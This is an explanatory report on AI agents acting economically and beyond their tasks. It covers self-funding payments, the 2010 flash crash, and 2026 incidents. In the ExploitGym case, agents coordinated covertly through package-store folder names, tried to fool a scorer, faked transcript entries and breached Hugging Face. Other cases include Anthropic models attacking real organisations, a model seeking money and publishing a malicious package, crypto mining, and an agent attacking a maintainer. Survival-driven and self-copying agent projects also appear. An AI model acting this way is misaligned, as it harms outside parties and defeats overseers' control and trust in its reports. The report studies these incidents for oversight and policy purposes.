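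To find payments that never reached an outsider, Ling and colleagues traced which wallets had funded one another and grouped the linked ones. Of 136.7 million payments, 21.2% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The rest went to recipients outside the payer's known group, who may or may not be independent of the payer.

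Payments within a group are poor evidence that independent buyers and sellers have adopted the system, though they are not necessarily fraudulent. A company that holds wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. Inflating the payment count is also cheap. Facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments, roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the payers paid none of these fees.

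Speculation accounts for some of the rest. Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, found that much of the volume in late 2025 looked like people creating speculative "meme" tokens. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, he tried to estimate how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from agents. A simple script that runs on a timer leaves the same record as an agent, so he looked for payers whose amounts were small and varied. He attributed 7.5% of the money, or about $1.9 million, to agents under a loose version of this test, and 0.6%, or about $154,000, under a strict version that also required months of activity and further signs of an agent. His method would miss an agent that does one job and always pays the same price, so the true figure could be higher.

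Some wallets already fit the popular image of a machine economy. Bitquery found one on Base that had made about three payments a second for 52 days, each worth less than a cent. Nobody approved the payments individually, but all 13.2 million went to the same address. Someone may have set up both wallets to inflate the count, or a firm may be buying a lot of data from one supplier. The ledger doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the wallet belongs to an agent with its own goal.

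### The 2010 Flash Crash

Agents' payments are still too small to move markets, so the best-studied case of automated traders interacting at high speed comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

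They traced much of the fall to a program that a fund used to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American share market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

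This trading made the market look busier, so the selling program sped up. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, for example, the program would sell 4,500 a minute instead of 900, even though few new buyers had arrived. Other researchers give more weight to other causes, including a trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel, but most agree that automated trading made the fall worse.

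All of these programs had assigned goals. The selling program followed its instruction exactly, but the instruction left out the price. The crash was therefore the kind of collapse that Tomašev and colleagues fear even from loyal agents. It is not evidence that a non-human goal would add to the danger.

The futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The pause worked without anyone knowing what each program was trying to do, so it would probably also have stopped a program with its own goal. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because they kept the records and knew which firms had traded.

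No central exchange can pause agents that buy from thousands of separate websites. But payments through x402 are more centralised than the technology's design suggests. Twenty wallets, all funded from the same source, relayed nine in ten of the payments that Bitquery counted on Base. Whoever runs those wallets could stop most of these payments at once, at least until the payers found another service to relay them.

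## Incidents in which agents acted beyond their task

A payment ledger records that one wallet paid another, but not why. Incident investigations can sometimes get closer to the reason for an agent's actions, because language models write out reasoning as they work and developers often keep it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of agents that broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The agent's goal in such cases may be one that a person assigned, one that it learned because training rewarded it, or a new one that neither its instructions nor its training explains.

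### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could hack. In each exercise, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The instructions allowed only the specified weakness and said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to find the limit of the models' abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

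Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what agents did when they got stuck. The three investigated at OpenAI's offices for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

On 8 July, a stuck agent noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up personal mailboxes and a system for vetoing one another's plans. After some agents posted under the wrong names, others began signing their messages cryptographically.

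The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag without solving the exercise. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

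One agent with a large budget became an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents tried to replace the target software with easier versions, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of their own work. Some experiments were likely to ruin the exercise for the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. They gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded four private code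 repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report in August gave a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, however, gave more weight to the scorer as a motive, because the agents could already produce the flags. The researchers had an AI system label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour.

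| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. About 60 were mainly looking for the scorer and about 30 for solutions or earlier attempts, though the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. In both groups, the agents broke in because of the exercise. The organising agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the exercises, as one would expect if it wanted access only to pass.

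The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One explained why it was carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections rarely changed what agents did, though one agent refused to join because the attack was malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed this as social engineering. The third agent was apparently the one that had found the stolen credentials. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

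Agents also faked entries in at least 96 of those transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The cases investigators found were small tests. The agents reasoned about fooling the scorer and showed little sign of wanting to deceive people, but a more extensive version of the same trick would have misled human readers too.

Neither report describes agents copying themselves to outside machines to keep running. The agents did take over a cloud workspace that another organisation had rented, and they launched much of the attack from it. They used it for the exercise, and nothing suggests that they were trying to accumulate computing power. Several agents also ran experiments that ended their own runs, which is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to survive.

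### How training contributed

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found that the process had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded.

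During one training run, agents became more likely to probe parts of the system they were not supposed to touch and to share data through unauthorised channels. Impossible exercises then gave them a reason to use what they had learned. The 198 unsolved exercises make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved exercise as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

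The agents were assigned to retrieve the flag by using the specified weakness, but training had rewarded passing. The two usually require the same behaviour, except when an exercise has no honest solution, and in that case the agents tried to pass anyway. This looks like goal misgeneralisation. Their goal was non-human in the strict sense, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to pass by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the goal was narrow, and the agents would have had no further use for Hugging Face once they had passed.

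Helping other agents is a better candidate for a new goal. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and some risked their own chances to help the group. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI attributes this to training models to collaborate through an official tool, a habit it says spread to situations where the tool was absent. Some of the agents that made sacrifices also had little to lose, because they had seen a flag they obtained by cheating and expected to be disqualified anyway. One of them reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

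The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and controls from its commercial products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A firmly held goal should have been harder to suppress. Even a reduction this large may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, a million runs on similar exercises would still produce about 500 attacks.

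### Two months of warnings

The agents had started leaving one another notes well before July. On 8 May, during training, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to break into the package store to reach the internet, and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen an agent doing so.

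In late June, agents gained administrator access to the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' heavy use of the store brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Another message board appeared the next day. The people leading the incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

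Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on before the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, and only on 20 July found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

This matters for markets because the agents did not hide from OpenAI particularly well. They kept their messages in a store that OpenAI ran, and they used it so heavily that it broke. A firm such as the bakery, with one owner and no security team, would probably have noticed even less.

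### Anthropic's test breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, involving four different models. In each, Anthropic had asked a model to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Unlike the ExploitGym instructions, Anthropic's instructions did not state which systems or methods were off limits.

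Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise's network. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is consistent with an agent that misunderstood its assigned goal and was careless about checking.

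An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later corrected this mistake and stopped. This may have been luck, since the model continued in most reruns.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest beyond its task. It needed an email address to publish a software package, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency so that it could buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email provider. It then published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

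Mythos 5's search for money is a small real-world example of an instrumental goal. Nobody had told it to acquire funds, but it looked for some as soon as they would help. It stopped looking once it had a free alternative, which an agent that valued money for its own sake would have had no reason to do.

Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding work. The model stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous proof that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls its behaviour reckless.

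The goal was assigned, but training may have made the model too persistent in pursuing it. The evidence for this is weaker than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single cause.

### A zoo, a mining program and a rejected contribution

In other incidents, agents had stranger or more trivial goals. In October 2026, one fleet of agents was traced to Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The agents were trying to answer a question about a zoo entrance. Somebody had presumably assigned them the question, but an outsider who saw only their activity would have had little chance of guessing the goal.

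ROME, an agent developed by a team affiliated with Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency during training. None of its tasks required this, and the researchers at first took the resulting security alerts for an ordinary breach. The most likely explanation is that the mining was a by-product of learning by trial and error, since agents in training try many things and code for mining is easy to find. Instrumental convergence would also predict mining, because it turns computing power into money. But to show that ROME had a goal of its own, the researchers would need evidence that it kept returning to mining when the setting changed, or that it tried to use the proceeds.

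In February 2026, a coding agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change. The agent then published an article that attacked him and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Its operator later said that nobody had told it to write the article, but it had standing instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

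| Incident | What people had asked for | What the agents did | Most likely source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Retrieve a flag using one specified weakness | Tried to fool the scorer and attacked another company | Learned from reward |
| Anthropic's tests | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Attacked real organisations | Assigned, and pursued recklessly |
| Tencent fleet | Answer a question about a zoo entrance | Acted beyond the task to get the answer | Assigned |
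| ROME | Complete training tasks | Mined cryptocurrency | Probably learned in training |
| Matplotlib | Contribute code and stand its ground | Published an attack on a maintainer | Partly assigned, partly filled in by the agent |

None of these cases clearly involves a new goal. ROME's behavior most resembles that of the bakery's stray copy, but the Hugging Face agents are better evidence of a goal that departs from what people wanted, because far more is known about their reasoning and training.

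### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Nobody disputes that the Hugging Face agents acted outside what their principal authorised, which makes them rogue in one sense of the word. But "rogue" also suggests a machine that has turned against its makers, and people disagree about whether that describes what happened.

One group sees the agents as too obedient. The essay in Social Europe calls them sophisticated instruments, and the technology site Techdirt also reads the incident as over-literal obedience. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent in its systems "wasn't trying to break things". The cyber security expert Oli Buckley takes a similar view in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of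 rogue AI*. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* blames "breathless headlines" for the impression that the models had rebelled.

Obedience explains what Opus 4.7 did fairly well, since nobody had told it which systems it could attack. It is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face incident, because those agents had instructions that ruled out other approaches, discussed the rule at length and looked for ways around it. An agent that followed its instructions exactly would have reported that the exercise was impossible. But the critics are right that the agents never stopped working on the exercise or on similar ones for their peers.

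Others think the word "rogue" fits. Krueger (2026) used it in March, before the attack, in *Rogue AI is already here*. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, regards what the Hugging Face agents did as an early form of rogue behaviour. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is nearing levels of agency and intelligence that could make it catastrophically dangerous. This claim is mainly about capability. Hundreds of agents organised themselves and broke into a well-defended company within days, and they could do the same for a worse goal.

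Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four types of rogue AI and says two have already occurred. Separating them makes sense because an agent that breaks a rule to pass a test calls for a different response than one that funds itself and pursues its own goals.

The readings also lead to different predictions. If the main problem was bad instructions, clearer rules and better tests should fix it, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports that. If training is instilling a drive to pass by any means, the problem should return in new forms as models improve. Anthropic's follow-up tests partly support both readings. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models misbehaved only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so nobody knows what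 they would do on the real internet.

### Outages that were not the work of a superintelligence

After the summer's incidents, people had reason to suspect AI when computer systems failed. During the November 2026 outages, an official repeated a suggestion that superintelligence had caused them, but investigations pointed to ordinary faults.

The suggestion was not absurd, given what agents had done in July, but ordinary faults cause outages all the time. Suppose that one large outage in a thousand is caused by an AI system acting on its own, and that such outages are ten times as likely as others to look sudden and mysterious. Then the chance that an AI system caused a given sudden, mysterious outage is only about 1%. Commands traced to an agent would be a better reason for suspicion, like the credentials and account names that linked OpenAI's files to the attack on Hugging Face.

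Investigators can also mistake an agent's actions for an ordinary security problem. ROME's researchers at first looked for an ordinary breach, and OpenAI treated the collapse of its package store as a security fault that it could patch. People tend to explain a failure by whatever they already expect, so early explanations deserve little weight, whether they blame the agent or an ordinary fault.

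### How far to trust the investigations

The reports are more reliable about what agents did than about why. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, which matched what OpenAI found. To determine motives, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. One of its automated monitors made the same mistake. It accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the setting was a simulation and would have let the incident pass.

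Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, most of them close to ones METR had already proposed, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could not run the research model that had led the attack. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because these were so long. Its analysis contained errors and tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was studying. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of their investigation, so the best evidence that the goal was learned from reward comes from OpenAI alone.

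Developers also find incidents late and may not find them all. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three breaches. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, but it used Claude to review the results. It also looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that misused resources inside the company.

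Fortune reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on a Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. This is worse than the conduct Anthropic found in its own four cases, where it says the models never tried to conceal evidence. Anthropic plans to assess the incident separately.

METR wants independent investigators to be able to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. It has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four breaches for at least eight weeks. Its investigators will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them.

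## Whether agents could support themselves, and how the law might treat them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack. Dean Ball points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026) that, as a last resort, somebody could have found those computers and shut them down. An agent that rented its own servers with money it had earned would be harder to stop, and there might be nobody to hold responsible for it. Whether many such agents could exist depends largely on whether they can earn more than they cost to run.

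### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that acts online without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- It works without real-time human supervision.
- It gets and manages enough money to run without a fixed human sponsor.
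- It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- It changes its methods when conditions change.

An agent could acquire these properties gradually, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or stops paying |
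| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The company hosting it closes its account |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts and authorities remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also revise its own methods and code | The same, but the agent adapts to whatever they try |

Most abandoned software on rented machines stops when somebody's payment card expires. Nobody had to design this safeguard, and the move from Level 1 to Level 2 removes it. Cancelling the bakery's card would stop its stray copy too, unless the copy had found its own paying customers.

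An agent can pay its own bills without having a goal of its own. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that pursue an objective set by a developer, such as making money or surviving, and never change it. Ball also distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. The Hugging Face attackers were rogue but depended on OpenAI for everything. A program that sold honest translations and paid for its own servers would be self-sovereign without being rogue.

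An assigned goal might still fade once nobody is watching. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine many agents ending up like the dead trader's program after their owners die or lose the keys to their wallets. They call such agents "feral" and expect them to eventually do whatever keeps them funded. Their work is speculative design, a kind of structured fiction, so it shows how this could happen but isn't evidence that it does.

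### The break-even calculation

Suppose an agent earns *r* dollars a day, costs *c* dollars a day to run, and needs *K* dollars to start a copy of itself. If it saves everything left over, it can afford a copy after

*K* / (*r* − *c*) days.

With *r* = $60, *c* = $50 and *K* = $300, the agent saves $10 a day and can start a copy after 30 days. If each copy does equally well, the population doubles every 30 days. But if earnings fall by more than a sixth, every agent loses money and the whole population eventually runs out. A 20% fall, to $48 a day, means each agent loses $2 a day. A 10% rise in earnings shortens the wait for a copy from 30 days to about 19.

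Besides electricity, the cost *c* in Qu and colleagues' analysis includes the model, any paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Those failures can easily determine whether an agent covers its costs. In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, an agent called Manus succeeded about 2.5% of the time. If each job pays $200 and each attempt costs $10, an agent with that success rate earns an average of $5 for every $10 it spends. It would break even at a success rate of 5%, and newer models may well do better than that on some kinds of work.

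Agents can already earn a little money. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its developer, costs around a dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent running day and night would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32. But nobody has shown that the blogging agent's costs were that low, or that a second week of 2,000 posts would earn as much as the first. Qu and colleagues say there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods.

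### How large a population could grow

In 2024, METR examined the threat of rogue agents that copy themselves and found no decisive barrier to their populations becoming large. This finding is about what could happen, and it doesn't establish that the agents would keep earning more than their costs as their numbers grew.

One reason to doubt it is that the agents would compete with one another. Suppose customers spend $6,000 a day on work that agents can do. If one agent earns $60 a day and copies itself so that the population doubles every 30 days, there would be about 100 agents after 200 days, together earning the full $6,000. Any further copies would have to share the same money. At 120 agents, each would earn $50 a day, which only covers its costs, and growth would stop.

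Ball similarly expects self-sovereign agents to do freelance work on sites such as Upwork, with competition pushing prices down until the work pays only enough to keep them running. Agents would then look for activities with higher margins, including crime. Besides fraud and theft, he expects them to search public data for embarrassing secrets. He is unsure how many agents there would be, or how much of their business would be criminal, because both depend on how people respond.

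By the same arithmetic, crime could matter even if few agents turned to it. If an agent earned $120 a day from fraud and its running costs stayed the same, it could afford a copy of itself in just over four days. Criminal agents could therefore multiply faster than honest ones unless the police and hosting companies found them very quickly. On this view, Ball's forecast is compatible with METR's finding, because low legal wages limit only the number of agents that rely on legal work. But criminals also compete with each other, and banks and the public learn to recognise a fraud once it becomes common.

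Some writers go further and argue that self-funding agents will evolve. They reason that agents that earn a surplus can copy themselves, the copies will differ in their tools and strategies, and those that earn more will leave more copies. Researchers have reported that some AI systems can copy themselves in controlled tests. For agents to evolve, their differences would also have to persist from one generation to the next, over enough generations to add up.

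Near the subsistence level, selection would be slow but strict. If every agent earns $50.50 a day, one that costs $50 a day to run needs 600 days to save for a $300 copy of itself, while one that costs $51 goes bankrupt. New niches or falling computing costs would speed up selection again.

Evolution could also weaken the link between an agent's goal and its developer's wishes. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each agent pays part of its surplus to its developer. With the original figures, an agent that pays 20% saves $8 a day and needs 37.5 days to afford a copy, while one that pays nothing needs 30. If each type begins with one agent and demand is unlimited, the type that pays nothing will be about five times as numerous after a year. A fault that stopped the payments would be enough to cause this if copies inherited it, even if no agent wanted independence. Developers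 could prevent this by making all copies draw on a single wallet under the developer's control. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that benefit developers to appear before fully independent ones.

### What the early attempts earned

Several projects have already tried to build agents that pay their own way, with mixed results.

| Project | Money that came in | Human support | How long the agents lasted |
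|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun, from December 2024 | Speculators bought the agents' tokens | Developers patched the system and kept a kill switch | The original was running after nearly five months; its 13 descendants were not |
| Automaton, from February 2026 | Unclear | The creator paid for servers | Unclear |
| OpenLife, from March 2026 | A first outside income | Researchers set budgets, opened accounts and made repairs | The project had run for about 12 weeks by mid-June and was continuing |

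Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing, created Spore.fun. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent launched a speculative "meme" coin, promoted it on the social network X, and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

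Thirteen descendants appeared over four further generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough for 2,280 days at $50 a day. The balance doesn't show what the agent could earn in an ordinary market, because the money came from people who hoped to resell a coin at a higher price, and that kind of demand can disappear suddenly.

The agents also needed more help than the project's rules suggested. Automated traders bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. In response, the developers first spread each launch across seven candidate coins, and later had agents test launches and abandon those that attracted suspicious buying. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need such protection are really evolving "in the wild".

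Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, give some support to the argument about evolution. They had identical code, but within two weeks they were posting different plans for their offspring. Adam's plan had no features for interacting with people, while Eve's was open to suggestions from the public. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each agent had stored in memory from its conversations, not to any intention. So copies can diverge quickly without anyone planning it. But both lines died out within months, and success depended mostly on a coin's popularity, which is a poor test of whether a trait helps an agent do useful work.

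Automaton is a more general attempt. Its creator, Sigil Wen, released software that gives an agent a wallet and lets it rent servers, buy web addresses and change its own code. His project, Conway Research, gives the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In practice, Wen often paid the agents' costs himself. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that thousands of agents were running, that they used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that those with a profitable strategy don't advertise it. That may be true, but without those details, the number of agents running is no evidence that they supported themselves.

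This project also soon attracted speculation. Members of the public launched a coin named CONWAY, whose total value briefly rose above $11 million before falling sharply, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, publicly criticised the experiment. A commentator at Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, shared Buterin's doubts about agents without meaningful oversight but wanted more such experiments in controlled settings.

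*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most closely observed attempt to have agents support themselves. The researchers gave six agents fixed monthly budgets and treated running out of money as death. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. The agents' mass posting drew little response, and online platforms blocked several of their attempts to make money. The project eventually reported its first outside income, though people had opened the agents' accounts and made changes the agents requested.

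OpenLife's agents had no assigned task and were organised around staying in operation. Masumori and colleagues built in this apparently non-human goal, as Zhang and Shang did in their simulated worlds. They removed a default instruction against self-preservation from OpenLife's agents and made survival depend on the budget.

Most agents that people set running and leave alone probably just spend what they are given. *The Graveyard*, a page on the website Build or Die, lists 66 agents that have stopped. One wrote the date to a file, waited five minutes and repeated this until its deposit was gone. Users shut down some of the others before their money ran out. The list leaves out any agents that succeeded, so it can't show what share survive.

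### Why a wallet is not independence

None of these projects produced an agent that was clearly outside the control of the people behind it. Allen and colleagues argue that people often confuse automation with autonomy when they talk about agents with wallets. A wallet lets a program pay without asking a person to approve each transaction, but it doesn't make the program more intelligent or stop anyone from switching off the server.

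The agents' builders controlled much of what the agents depended on. Phala hosted Spore.fun's agents on its own servers, and Wen bought machines for Automaton's agents to run on. Spore.fun used special sections of processors that hide a program's data and keys even from the computer's owner. The owner therefore can't take over the wallet but can still unplug the computer. The agents also needed X to attract buyers, and Hu and Rong note that X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative.

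A more capable agent could depend less on any one company by running a freely downloadable model, instead of paying a developer for access, and by keeping copies with several hosts. Ball imagines groups of agents spread across dozens of cloud providers. But every copy still needs a physical machine, and the machine's owner can refuse to run it.

Hosts could shrink the population of agents without finding every copy. In the example, an agent saves $10 a day and needs $300 to replace itself. If hosts shut agents down after 20 days on average, each saves only about $200 and the population shrinks. If agents last 40 days on average, it grows. Qu and colleagues make the general point that a population persists when it creates copies faster than others remove them. But a host needs a reason to look for agents that pay their bills on time, and the law could provide one.

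### What the law says now

The law currently treats an agent as something that people use. Qu and colleagues write that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and that liability usually falls on developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

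Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, adds that agents cannot own assets or enter binding agreements. Putting an agent inside a shell company or a trust doesn't fully solve this, because the company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. A program with a wallet can still control money it doesn't legally own. The bakery's stray copy couldn't sue someone who cheated it, and anyone it cheated would have to find a person or company behind it.

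Existing law accepts contracts that software makes for people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every American state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The parties to the contract are still the people or businesses that use the agents. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, but these laws don't forbid anyone to run an agent.

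### Banning self-sovereign agents

A ban would aim to make running or hosting such an agent too risky to be worthwhile. It would probably have the most effect on people who release agents deliberately. Ball has met some, a few of them wealthy, who intend to release groups of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe software can't be dangerous. At least some of them might reconsider if they could go to prison for it.

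Ball nevertheless opposes a complete ban. He argues that some self-sovereign agents may do useful work for very little money, and that shutting them out of legal business would push them towards crime, much as the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. Another objection is that a ban can't reach everyone. Qu and colleagues think that controls by governments and hosting companies would make such agents rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

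The comparison with drugs is weaker if most self-sovereign agents would turn to crime anyway, as Ball's forecast about subsistence wages suggests some would. A ban would then prevent less honest work. Demand for what is banned also matters. Millions of people want drugs, but a customer who wants a translation doesn't need a self-sovereign agent and can buy it from an agent that has an owner.

### Making deployers liable

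Under a liability rule, whoever released an agent would pay for the harm it did. Deployers would then have a reason to test agents, limit their budgets and keep a way to stop them. The rule would affect the agent itself mainly through those precautions.

The main objection is that the deployer may be dead, anonymous or unable to pay. The harm may also be hard to trace to anyone's decision after an agent has changed its methods and produced several generations of copies. Hu and Fangting discuss a harder case, in which an agent plans a crime and hires people for small jobs without telling them what the jobs are for. The workers don't know enough to be guilty, and the law doesn't regard software as capable of criminal intent.

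Qu and colleagues suggest giving an agent a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine it, order it to stop or seize its funds. The agent might also have to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that people could use this status to profit from an agent without answering for what it does, so they would also keep anyone who enabled or benefited from the agent liable.

A bond would also slow the growth of an agent population. If each new copy had to deposit $1,000, starting one would cost $1,300 instead of $300, and an agent saving $10 a day would need 130 days to afford it. An honest agent could eventually get the deposit back. But an agent that ignored the rule would still need only 30 days, so the bond would favor law-breakers unless hosts refused to serve agents that hadn't paid it.

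### Registered identity

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. An agent working for a person would carry proof of whose it was, and a self-sovereign agent would be registered as having no owner. If an agent committed crimes, the authorities could freeze its assets and exclude it from legal business. By default, ownerless agents could not buy houses or operate heavy machinery. Ball also wants people to still be able to speak anonymously online.

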